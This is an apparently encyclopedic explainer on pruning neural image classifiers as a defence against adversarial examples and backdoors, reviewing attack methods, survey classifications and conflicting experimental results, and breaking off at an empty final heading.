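# Neural network pruning as a defence against adversarial attacks

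## What are pruning and adversarial attacks?

Neural network pruning is the removal of weights, or of whole units, from a neural network according to a rule. Its usual purpose is to reduce the memory and energy that the network needs to run. Researchers have also tried it as a defence against attackers, with three aims. Some hoped that removing weights would make an ordinary network harder to fool. Others start with a network that already resists attack and try to shrink it without losing that resistance. Pruning can also remove hidden behaviour that an attacker planted in the network during training.

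### Weights, masks and the pruning problem

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, which are networks that take the pixel values of an image as input and return a score for each possible class. The class with the highest score is the network's prediction. The network computes these scores through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, each neuron depends only on a small patch of the previous layer, and the network applies the same small block of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. The outputs of one filter together form a channel.

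Training sets the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's predictions are from the correct labels on a set of training images. It uses gradient descent, which calculates the direction each weight should move to reduce the loss, moves each weight a small step in that direction, and repeats the process many times.

Pruning starts from the suspicion that many of these weights are superfluous. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of 26 methods, state the task as a search for a mask. Let θ be the list of all p weights and m a list of p ones and zeros, where a one keeps the weight in that position and a zero removes it. If the pruned network may keep at most k weights, the problem is:

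min over m of Σᵢ L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ, yᵢ), where ‖m‖₀ ≤ k

Here L is the loss on training image xᵢ with label yᵢ, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and ‖m‖₀ counts the ones in the mask. The sparsity, which is the share of weights that pruning removes, determines k. At 90% sparsity, a network of 61 million weights keeps 6.1 million.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a network of useful size. Even a network of 100 weights, of which 10 are kept, has about 17 trillion possible masks. Gradient descent cannot optimise the mask directly, because it needs to make small changes and each entry must be either zero or one. Practical methods therefore solve an easier problem, such as learning a continuous score for each weight, or use a rule of thumb.

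The simplest pruning rule is to remove the weights closest to zero. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a broad survey of the field, also counts it among the most effective. The rule can be applied to single weights (unstructured pruning) or to whole filters or neurons (structured pruning). In structured pruning, it ranks each group by the sum of its absolute weights. The rule assumes that a weight near zero contributes little to the output, so removing it does little harm on ordinary images. Much of the research on robust pruning concerns whether small weights are equally dispensable when the network is under attack.

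The usual pruning procedure comes from Han, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They trained a full network, removed every weight below a threshold, and then trained the remaining weights further while the mask held the others at zero. The remaining weights kept their trained values, which worked better than reinitialising them. With this last stage, called fine-tuning, they cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million without losing accuracy. Without it, accuracy began to drop when about a third of the weights were still in place. Retraining AlexNet took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training. Several rounds of pruning and retraining also reached a higher sparsity than one aggressive cut.

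### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how many small changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a unit adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size a. An attacker who can change every input by ε can raise the sum by ε × a × n by increasing the inputs with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights. An image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel has 3,072 inputs. If a = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each input shifts the sum by only about 0.0003 on average, but together they shift it by almost 1.

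The quantity ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A claim of robustness means little without it, since an attacker with an unlimited budget could replace the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 per pixel value, i.e. eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust networks, uses that budget for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Researchers choose such budgets so that no permitted change alters the image's true label. A limit on the change to each separate pixel value is called an ℓ∞ limit. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the overall length of the change, and a network that withstands attacks of one type may do much less well against the other.

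What the attacker knows matters as much as how far the attacker may go. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by this in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning:

- In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights. The assumption is generous to the attacker, and the reason for making it is to test the worst case.
- In a black-box attack the attacker can at most send inputs to the network and read the answers, which may be scores for each class or only the predicted label. Recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 such queries.
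- In a transfer attack the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the real target. This often works, because different networks tend to misclassify the same examples.

An attacker can use the original, full-sized network as a substitute for the pruned one, crafting adversarial examples on the full network and transferring them to the pruned one. An experiment that only does this is a weaker test than a white-box attack on the pruned network itself. An adaptive attack is a stronger test still, because the attacker knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it.

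### How the standard attacks work

Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, downwards. The common white-box attacks hold the weights fixed and follow the gradient with respect to the input, upwards. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest of them, the fast gradient sign method or FGSM, which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attack moves every pixel value up or down by the full budget, in whichever direction raises the loss. It is fast because it needs only one gradient computation. It is also crude, because the gradient at the starting point may poorly predict the loss at the edge of the budget.

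Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and may try several starting points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

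This was somewhat optimistic. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, the cross-entropy. To address these failures, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and has no settings to tune. Two are improved versions of PGD that halve their step when progress stalls and resume from the best point so far; one keeps the cross-entropy and the other uses a loss that is harder to disable. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. A network counts as robust on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and did not claim that it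 finds every adversarial example.

### Training and pruning against an attacker

The best-established defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples generated afresh against its current weights. Mądry and colleagues put it as a contest between two optimisations. For a set of training images it reads:

min over θ of Σᵢ ( max over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ), where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

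In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δᵢ within the budget that most increases the loss on image i. In the outer minimization, the defender chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed images, so training takes several times more computation.

Mądry and colleagues also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. The boundary between classes has to stay outside a whole region around every image, which makes it more complicated. Pruning reduces capacity, so it could make this resistance harder to achieve.

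Adversarial pruning is the attempt to do both at once. Piras and colleagues obtain its formula by putting the mask into the one for adversarial training:

min over m of Σᵢ ( max over δᵢ of L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ), where ‖m‖₀ ≤ k and ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

The task is now to choose which k weights to keep so that the attacker can gain as little as possible. This combines the enormous number of possible masks in ordinary pruning with the compute-intensive inner attack of adversarial training. The formula holds the weights θ fixed, but most methods also adjust them, either along with the mask or in fine-tuning afterwards.

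### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. For example, Croce and Hein tested one of the adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It classified 8,714 correctly without an attack and 4,404 of these correctly under AutoAttack at 8/255, so its clean accuracy was 87.14% and its robust accuracy 44.04%. Both percentages are shares of all 10,000 images, so an image that the network already gets wrong without an attack also counts against its robust accuracy.

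Under Square Attack alone, the same network would have scored 53.10%. The two figures differ only because one search was better than the other. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore always an upper bound on the true value, which is the share of images for which no successful change exists within the budget. A better attack may still find changes that earlier attacks missed. Certified robustness gives a lower bound by counting only the images for which there is a mathematical guarantee that no change within the budget alters the prediction, but this bound is often far below the true value.

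### Gradient masking

Measured robustness can be much higher than true robustness when a defence interferes with the attacker's gradients. Suppose someone multiplies all of a network's class scores by 1,000. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so the network makes the same predictions and every adversarial example still works. But the probability of the top class now rounds to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a milder form of this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network, which had 79.67% accuracy under their cross-entropy version of PGD but 40.22% under the full AutoAttack.

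This is gradient masking, in which the defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven depended on gradient masking. Some used operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness at test time, and others passed the input through such a long chain of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded. Adaptive attacks got around each of these obstacles, for instance by averaging the gradient over many random draws, and broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partially.

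Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs of gradient obfuscation: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger perturbation budget doesn't help the attacker, and an unlimited budget doesn't always let the attack succeed. Many researchers then took the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that it isn't proof, because the signs don't cover every case. Pruning changes a network's gradients as well as its predictions, so a robustness gain shown against only one gradient attack deserves the same suspicion.

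### Backdoors

In a backdoor attack, unlike an attack with adversarial examples, the attacker acts before the network goes into use. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, considered a user who pays someone else to train a network or downloads one ready-made. A malicious trainer can add images that contain a chosen pattern, called a trigger, to the training data with a false label, so that the network learns to give that label to images with the trigger. In one demonstration, a street-sign classifier identified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when it carried a particular sticker. Users do not find the problem in their own tests, because the network is accurate on images without the trigger. Unlike the weaknesses that adversarial examples exploit, which honestly trained networks also have, a backdoor is put there deliberately, so it may sit in particular weights or neurons that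 a defender could find and delete. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen class. A good defence brings this rate close to zero without reducing clean accuracy.

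## How are pruning defences classified?

The most basic way to classify pruning defences is by aim, because the aim determines what counts as success. One aim is to make an ordinary network more resistant to attack than it was before pruning. Jordao and Pedrini (2021), in *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, claim that removing filters and whole layers achieves this, while Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, found that filter pruning made little difference.

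Researchers who prune an adversarially trained network expect it to lose some robustness, and a good method limits that loss. Removing a backdoor by pruning is hard because it depends on finding the weights or neurons behind it. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) write in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* that existing pruning defences often fail to identify these parameters accurately.

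### Why evidence for one aim is not evidence for another

Suppose an adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 44%, and a pruned copy with a tenth of the weights has 42%. Pruning has preserved robustness very well, but the result doesn't support the idea that pruning confers it, because the robustness came from adversarial training and pruning reduced it by two points. If pruning raised an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 2% to 8%, it would have improved robustness, but that would not show that the same pruning rule spares the weights an adversarially trained network depends on.

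Backdoors need separate tests because robust accuracy measures resistance to input changes within a small size limit, and a trigger can be a much larger change, such as a visible sticker. Pruning that only shrinks a network may also leave the trigger working. *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data* (2025) reports that standard pruning at a setting of 0.5 lowered the clean accuracy of a sensor-data classifier without making it more resistant to a trigger-based attack.

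Robustness to adversarial examples may even make backdoors worse. Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that networks became more vulnerable to backdoors as they became more robust to adversarial examples. NeurIPS (2020), which published the paper, suggested more narrowly in its meta-review that robust networks rely on different features and so tend to pick up triggers that are consistent with the class of the images carrying them. But in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), adversarial training on images of handwritten digits cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to at most 5%. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) partly reconciles these results, because protection in its experiments depended on the kind of perturbation used in training. None of these results concerns pruning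 directly, but they make it unsafe to assume that a pruned network that is still robust to adversarial examples is also safe from backdoors.

### When to prune

The most detailed classification covers methods that aim to preserve robustness during pruning. Piras and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers on pruning and robustness and identified 26 that propose a new adversarial pruning method. They sort these methods by when pruning happens and how each method selects what to remove.

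Fifteen methods prune after training. They extend the usual procedure of training, pruning and fine-tuning, and nearly all use adversarial training both before and after pruning. Most reach the target sparsity in one step, but a few prune in rounds, for example removing 30% of the original weights in each of three rounds to reach 90% sparsity. Papers that compared the two approaches found negligible differences.

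Six methods prune before training, although they usually need some preliminary training to find the mask, which determines which weights to keep. These methods build on the lottery ticket hypothesis, the conjecture that a large, randomly initialised network contains a small subnetwork that could match the full network's performance if trained alone. The researcher partly trains the full network, uses the result to choose a mask, and resets the remaining weights to their starting values or to new random ones. The small network then goes through the main adversarial training. RST skips this last stage because it searches for a mask that makes the network robust with its random weights unchanged.

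The remaining five prune during training, learning the mask and the weights together in a single run. A weight removed early can return later, but another must then be removed to keep the sparsity constant.

### How to prune

Pruning defences, like ordinary pruning methods, can remove single weights or whole units. Of the 26 methods, 21 can remove single weights and 13 can remove whole units, so eight can do both. Removing single weights gives a method more freedom and usually loses less accuracy at the same sparsity, but ordinary hardware gains little speed from zeros scattered through a layer. Removing whole filters makes the network smaller in a way any hardware can exploit. All six methods that prune before training remove only single weights.

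The pruning criterion is the rule that ranks the candidates for removal. Seven methods remove the smallest weights. Four others first run a solver, an optimisation procedure that trains the network for robustness while pushing it towards the required number of non-zero weights, and then remove the smallest weights. Two add a regulariser, a training term that keeps weights small, so that removing weights later should do less harm. Half of the methods therefore end by removing the smallest weights.

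Eleven methods use an importance score instead. Some learn one score per weight by minimising the loss on adversarial examples, so a small weight can be kept if robustness depends on it. Others compute the score from a property of the network, such as how strongly a filter responds to the fine, high-frequency detail in which adversarial changes are thought to lie. The last two methods fit none of these groups. RFP ranks filters by the size of their gradients, and BCS-P samples connections from a probability distribution learned during training.

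The table shows when each method prunes and by what criterion, using the survey's names. Names such as Li20 stand for a first author and a year.

| Criterion | After training (15) | Before training (6) | During training (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest importance score (11) | 9, including HYDRA and HARP | 1: RST | 1: InTrain |
| Smallest weight (7) | 1: Sehwag19 | 5, including Li20 and RobustBird | 1: FlyingBird |
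| Smallest weight after a solver (4) | 3, including RADMM and PwoA | none | 1: DNR |
| Smallest weight after a regulariser (2) | 1: RSR | none | 1: TwinRep |
| Other (2) | 1: RFP | none | 1: BCS-P |

Importance scores are the most common criterion among methods that prune after training, while methods that prune before training most often remove the smallest weights. Piras and colleagues explain that researchers who search for subnetworks before training usually put more effort into the search procedure than into the criterion. The counts cover the 26 methods in the survey and leave out newer ones such as *S2AP* (2025).

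### The same sparsity in each layer, or one target for the network

A method must also decide how to spread the removals over the layers. Local pruning removes the same share of every layer. Global pruning sets one target for the whole network and lets the layers differ. Biswas (2026), in *Input-Layer Starvation*, writes the two versions of the smallest-weight rule as two thresholds. Both keep a weight only if its absolute value exceeds τ:

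Local: τₗ = Qₛ(|Wₗ|), a separate threshold for each layer l

Global: τ = Qₛ(|W|), a single threshold for all layers

Here Wₗ contains the weights of layer l, W contains the weights of the whole network, s is the sparsity, and Qₛ is the value below which a fraction s of the weights' absolute values fall.

For example, a network might have two layers, with layer A passing its output to layer B. Layer A has the weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and layer B has 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pruning the network to 50% sparsity removes four of the eight weights.

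| Rule | Kept in layer A | Kept in layer B | Sum of removed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Global | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | none | 1.1 |

The global rule does better by its own measure because the weights it removes add up to less, but removing them disconnects the network's input from its output. The network therefore makes the same prediction for every image, and no attack can change it. On the CIFAR-10 test set, which has equally many images in each of its ten classes, both clean and robust accuracy would be 10%, the same as random guessing.

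Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, call this failure layer-collapse, in which a method removes every weight in one layer while removable weights remain in others. They point out that a network of N weights in L layers can shrink by a factor of at most N/L before some layer must be empty. In the example, this factor is 8/2 = 4, which leaves one weight in each layer. The global rule fails beyond a factor of 1.6, when five weights are left and only one is in layer B.

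The example is an extreme case. Tanaka and colleagues mainly studied networks pruned before any training, when a weight's size reflects little more than the random distribution it came from. *A Probabilistic Approach to Neural Network Pruning* (2021), which models small weights as balls falling at random into bins, finds that in trained networks they rarely all sit in one layer. Many modern networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it, so the signal can still get through if the layer is emptied. In *DropNet*'s (2022) experiments, a global rule for removing filters nearly matched its layer-by-layer version on ResNet18, which has skip connections, but the global rule did worse than random removal on VGG19, which has none.

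Local pruning can also fail if a layer is already very small. Biswas pruned a detector of network attacks whose first layer had only 192 weights. Removing 80% of the weights in each layer left the first with 38, and 46% of its filters lost all their input. The detector's macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every class equally, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. With global pruning at the same overall sparsity, it fell by only 0.013. Recomputing the averages that the network uses to normalise its signals, without changing any weights, reduced the loss from local pruning to 0.039, so the missing weights were not the whole cause. This preprint covers one small type of network on ordinary traffic data and did not test adversarial examples, but it shows that pruning every layer equally is not necessarily the safe choice. Tanaka and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that global ranking usually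 performs far better, provided that no layer collapses.

Piras and colleagues count 11 local and 15 global methods, but their table lists BCS-P as both and leaves AWT, which prunes before training, unspecified. "Global" also covers two different designs. Some methods apply one threshold to the whole network, as in the example. Others, such as HARP and FlyingBird, search for a good sparsity for each layer, which gives them a way to avoid emptying a layer.

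### A different grouping, and what both leave out

Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, divide the literature by the relation between pruning and robust training. Their review is much smaller, with eight works on pruning in three groups:

- Three works study the effect of pruning itself, and ask whether it offers any inherent protection. Jordao and Pedrini's is one of them.
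- Four combine a fixed mask with robust training. Three of these also appear among the 26 methods of Piras and colleagues, including HYDRA and RADMM. The fourth, ATMC, combines pruning with quantization, which stores weights at lower precision.
- One, RDI-Nets, prunes dynamically: the network can stop at an early layer for some inputs and skip the rest.

This grouping separates the question of whether pruning confers robustness from that of whether robustness can survive pruning. Piras and colleagues discuss studies of pruning alone only as related work. The separation is imperfect because one of their 26 methods, SR-GKP, uses ordinary training both before and after pruning, which puts it closer to the attempts to confer robustness. A method's group is also a poor guide to how it works. HYDRA, which learns importance scores, is in the same group as RADMM, which runs a solver.

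The scheme of Piras and colleagues does not cover dynamic pruning, because it assumes a single mask that stays fixed once training ends. In a dynamic network, the input determines which parts run, so an attacker who alters an image may also change which layers process it. Dynamic pruning also offers a different benefit than a fixed mask does. Pavlitska and colleagues note that RDI-Nets save up to 30% of the computation but do not make the stored network smaller.

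Neither scheme covers backdoor removal, which would be awkward to add. A defender who receives a finished network can prune it only after training, so classifying methods by when they prune would distinguish few of them. The defender also has no target sparsity and aims to remove only as many parameters as it takes to disable the trigger. The pruning criterion must identify the parameters that respond to the trigger, and these may matter little for ordinary images or adversarial examples.

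Both reviews are also almost entirely about image networks, mostly convolutional ones. Piras and colleagues exclude vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and describe adversarial pruning for language as largely unexplored. The definitions would fit language models poorly too, because an attacker who writes a prompt doesn't need to stay within a small numerical distance of an original input.

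## Does pruning alone protect a network against adversarial examples?

Several research groups have pruned networks that were not trained on adversarial examples, and then attacked them. Some report that pruning made the networks more robust, while others report that it made them less robust or had no effect. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of attack, since a weak attack can make almost any network look robust.

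### The first experiments

Pavlitska and colleagues trace the question back to Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), who removed the smallest weights or filters from a small network for handwritten digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10. The pruned networks were about as accurate as the originals on unaltered images but did worse under FGSM, a single-step attack. PGD, which takes many steps, defeated both the pruned and the original networks. Wang and colleagues suspected that pruning had removed capacity needed for robustness. Their paper remained unpublished because its experiments were not solid enough, so it is weak evidence that pruning makes networks more vulnerable. The PGD result matters more, because networks that PGD already defeats have little robustness to lose.

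Guo, Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018). They trained ten copies each of four networks, two on MNIST's handwritten digits and two on CIFAR-10. They pruned in rounds, each time removing the smallest third of the remaining weights and then retraining.

Guo and colleagues measured accuracy under FGSM and a variant that starts with a random step. They also ran two attacks that search for the smallest change, measured by ℓ2 norm, that alters the prediction, and recorded the average size of that change. A more robust network requires a larger change. DeepFool treats the network as linear near the current image, steps to the closest class boundary, and repeats until the prediction changes. The Carlini–Wagner attack runs a longer optimisation that balances the size of the change against its success in altering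 the prediction.

On all four networks, robustness rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell. The gain under Carlini–Wagner deserves more weight than the gain under FGSM, because Carlini–Wagner searches far more thoroughly for adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues did not run PGD, but they did compute CLEVER scores, which estimate how large a change any attack would need but don't guarantee it.

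Their tests of two very sparse MNIST networks, which they downloaded ready-made, show that the measured effect of pruning can depend on the attack. LeNet-300-100, with 98.2% of its weights removed, looked more robust than the full network under FGSM but less robust under DeepFool. Its accuracy under FGSM was 38.2%, compared with 26.6% for the full network, while the average change that DeepFool needed was 1.11 instead of 1.39. Part of this difference between the attacks may be real, because FGSM has an ℓ∞ limit and DeepFool minimises an ℓ2 length, but a researcher who ran only FGSM would have concluded that pruning helped. LeNet-5, with 99.1% of its weights removed, did worse than its unpruned version on both measures.

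Similarly, sparse linear classifiers resisted FGSM better than dense ones, but their resistance to ℓ2 attacks stayed the same or fell slightly. For a classifier that separates ones from sevens, the average size of the DeepFool perturbation fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round of pruning.

Guo and colleagues also made networks sparse with a training penalty that pushes neurons' outputs towards zero. When the share of inactive neurons feeding the last layer of LeNet-300-100 rose from 45% to 76%, accuracy under FGSM rose from 28.6% to 39.9%. At 95% inactive neurons, it fell to 21.0%, while accuracy on unaltered images barely changed, from 98.2% to 98.0%. Testing a sparse network only on unaltered images could therefore miss this loss.

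### The same pruned networks under several attacks

In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) ran a much broader set of experiments, pruning four networks in nine ways each. They removed single weights, whole filters or kernels (the part of a filter that reads one input channel), and chose which to remove by size within each layer, by size across the network, or at random. They halved the number of remaining weights in each round and retrained the network, until one weight in 64 was left.

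They attacked each pruned network directly, with full access to its weights, and used three attacks:

- PGD, with 40 steps and a random start, had an ℓ∞ limit.
- Carlini–Wagner had an ℓ2 limit.
- The Brendel–Bethge attack had an ℓ0 limit, which restricts how many pixels may change but not by how much. It starts from an image of another class and follows the class boundary back towards the original image.

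Merkle and colleagues report the most detail for a ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. The table gives its accuracy in percent after pruning removes the smallest weights across the whole network.

| Test | Unpruned | 50% sparsity | 75% | 87.5% | 93.75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 86.0 |
| PGD, ε = 0.5/255 | 55.2 | 56.9 | 56.3 | 52.4 | 42.8 |
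| PGD, ε = 1/255 | 34.8 | 37.7 | 34.7 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner, ε = 20 | 34.5 | 34.3 | 32.7 | 30.9 | 23.6 |
| Brendel–Bethge, 120 pixels | 33.9 | 37.2 | 33.2 | 24.2 | 13.4 |

At 50% sparsity the network does slightly better under most attacks, and at 75% it does about as well as before pruning. At 93.75% it is still slightly more accurate than the unpruned network on ordinary images, but its accuracy under the stronger PGD attack has fallen by more than half. This agrees with Guo and colleagues' warning that robustness declines before clean accuracy does.

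The gains are small, at most 3.4 percentage points in this series. Merkle and colleagues tested ResNet18 on 256 images, so three points correspond to about eight images. The standard error of a single accuracy near 35% on that many images is also about three points. They averaged five training runs, which reduces the noise, and found the same pattern in the other three networks, using 1,000 images for each. Moderate pruning therefore probably did no harm in these tests, but the evidence that it helped is weaker.

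The Carlini–Wagner attack was one exception. Even at high sparsity, at least one pruning method always made the network more robust than the unpruned one, and removing filters worked better than removing single weights. Merkle and colleagues call this intriguing but don't explain it. Removing filters could also sharply reduce clean accuracy. When filters were removed by size across the network, ResNet18 had a clean accuracy of 66.6% with a sixteenth of its weights left and 37.9% with a sixty-fourth. Accuracy was higher when filters were removed at random, at 80.4% and 61.5%.

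Merkle and colleagues suggest that a defender who knows the type and strength of the coming attack could choose the pruning method that works best against it. They concede that defenders rarely know this, and therefore also look for settings that do reasonably well against all three attacks. They used only gradient-based attacks, arguing that pruning doesn't mask gradients, but did not check this with a gradient-free attack.

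The largest ℓ∞ budget in the ResNet18 tests was 1/255, which is a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet and an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. Attacks of that size still made the unpruned ResNet18 misclassify most images.

### A large gain in 2026

Sazdar, Tavassolipour and Hosseini (2026), in *Domain-Aware Pruning*, report much larger gains. They mainly wanted a network that copes with unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches when it has trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons. They froze the weights of a trained ResNet-50 and learned a mask that tends to keep a weight if the different kinds of training images would all push it in the same direction, and to remove it otherwise.

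They compared the original network with a version at 80% sparsity. The table shows accuracy in percent on PACS, a collection of images from seven classes in four visual styles. These results are for images in the styles the network had trained on.

| Budget | FGSM, dense | FGSM, 80% sparse | PGD, dense | PGD, 80% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 81.0 | 91.4 |
| 1/255 | 87.0 | 92.5 | 65.0 | 85.0 |
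| 2/255 | 80.5 | 88.4 | 35.5 | 69.3 |
| 4/255 | 72.5 | 81.6 | 15.7 | 40.7 |
| 8/255 | 65.1 | 71.5 | 5.7 | 12.4 |

Under PGD at 2/255, the sparse network beat the dense one by 34 points, far more than in any of Merkle and colleagues' experiments. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, the gain peaked at about 15 points, and the sparse network lost 3.7 points of clean accuracy.

Sazdar and colleagues used rather weak attacks. Their PGD attack took five steps at budgets up to 1/255 and ten at larger ones, compared with 40 for Merkle and colleagues. Its steps were also coarse, at half the budget each. If the attack starts from the unaltered image, it can only leave each pixel value unchanged or shift it up or down by half or all of the budget. Sazdar and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or any attack that works without gradients.

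They argue that the gap is wider under PGD than under FGSM, which suggests real resistance. PGD beats FGSM on both networks and larger budgets do more damage, so the most obvious signs of gradient masking are missing. But Popovic and colleagues showed that the absence of these signs is weak evidence against masking. The sparse network's mask also had a long period of additional training, which may have made the network's predictions more confident and its gradients harder for PGD to use. Running AutoAttack on both networks would test this.

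It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from removing weights. Sazdar and colleagues attacked only one kind of sparse network, so they could not compare it with one pruned by a simpler rule. At 80% sparsity, removing the smallest weights without fine-tuning cut accuracy on unfamiliar styles from 84.4% to 46.9%, so that network would have been a poor comparison. At 60% sparsity, accuracy was still 82.3%, and attacking that network would have shown whether their more elaborate rule was necessary.

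### Why the results conflict

A single-step attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. In the PACS table, the dense network classifies 65.1% of images correctly under FGSM at 8/255, but only 5.7% under PGD. A gain of a few points under FGSM is therefore weak evidence of protection against a determined attacker. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that neither of the two studies with positive results in their review, by Guo and colleagues and by Jordao and Pedrini, used PGD.

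The budget also affects the size of the gain. Both networks withstand very small budgets and fail at large ones, so any difference is greatest in between. In the PACS results, the difference is 10 points at 0.5/255, 34 at 2/255 and 7 at 8/255. Merkle and colleagues chose budgets so that the weakest attack barely affected the unpruned network and the strongest fooled it on more than half of the images. This is sensible for detecting an effect, but it doesn't show that the effect persists at the budgets used to judge defences.

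A third difference is retraining. Guo and colleagues and Merkle and colleagues retrained after every round of pruning. In *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) removed the smallest weights of a CIFAR-10 network without fine-tuning. At low sparsity, the pruned network behaved much like the original under FGSM, and at higher sparsity its clean accuracy dropped quickly. They explain that the attacker can still compute the sparse network's gradient and that the perturbation still passes through the remaining weights. Pavlitska and colleagues likewise found that most networks in their review were more robust when researchers retrained them after pruning.

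However, a retrained network may have an unfair advantage if the dense network it is compared with has had less training. This concern is most serious for Jordao and Pedrini's results, because they fine-tuned their pruned networks on augmented data (training images with artificial variations). They removed filters and layers from several networks, including ResNet56 and VGG16, using five pruning criteria, and tested them with FGSM, transferred attacks, partly covered images and changes that leave an image's meaning intact. Pruning improved robustness in these tests, and no criterion was best against all the attacks. Augmentation can itself make a network better at handling altered images, so it may account for part of the gain. It can't account for all of it, because they also saw improvements when they removed single filters without changing the other parameters.

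They also compared pruning with other defences and found that its average improvement was among the best. Those defences mostly augmented the training images, such as by blending two images or covering part of one. The comparison did not include adversarial training, the defence that pruning would need to match.

Finally, the studies pruned to different degrees. Merkle and colleagues found that the same method on the same network gained three points under PGD at 50% sparsity and lost nine at 87.5%. Two researchers could therefore use identical attacks and reach opposite conclusions only because one removed more weights.

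### Transferred and direct attacks

Vora and colleagues instead crafted adversarial examples on the dense network and applied them to its pruned version. They found that the pruned network was about as robust as the dense one. This is relevant when an attacker has the original network, perhaps because it is public, but not the pruned copy. Jordao and Pedrini also included such attacks.

A pruned network can resist a transferred attack either because it needs larger changes before it misclassifies an image, or because pruning and retraining have moved its class boundaries slightly, so that changes designed for the dense network no longer work. In the second case, other changes that are just as small still make the pruned network misclassify images, and an attacker with a copy of it can find them by running PGD on it directly. Developers often prune networks to run them on phones and other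 small devices, where an attacker may well be able to obtain a copy.

A successful transfer is more informative. An attacker with full access to the pruned network can always submit the examples crafted on the dense one, so the best direct attack must do at least as well as the transferred one. A direct attack that does worse has missed adversarial examples that exist. This happened with the best-known attempt to use pruning alone as a defence.

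### Random pruning while the network runs

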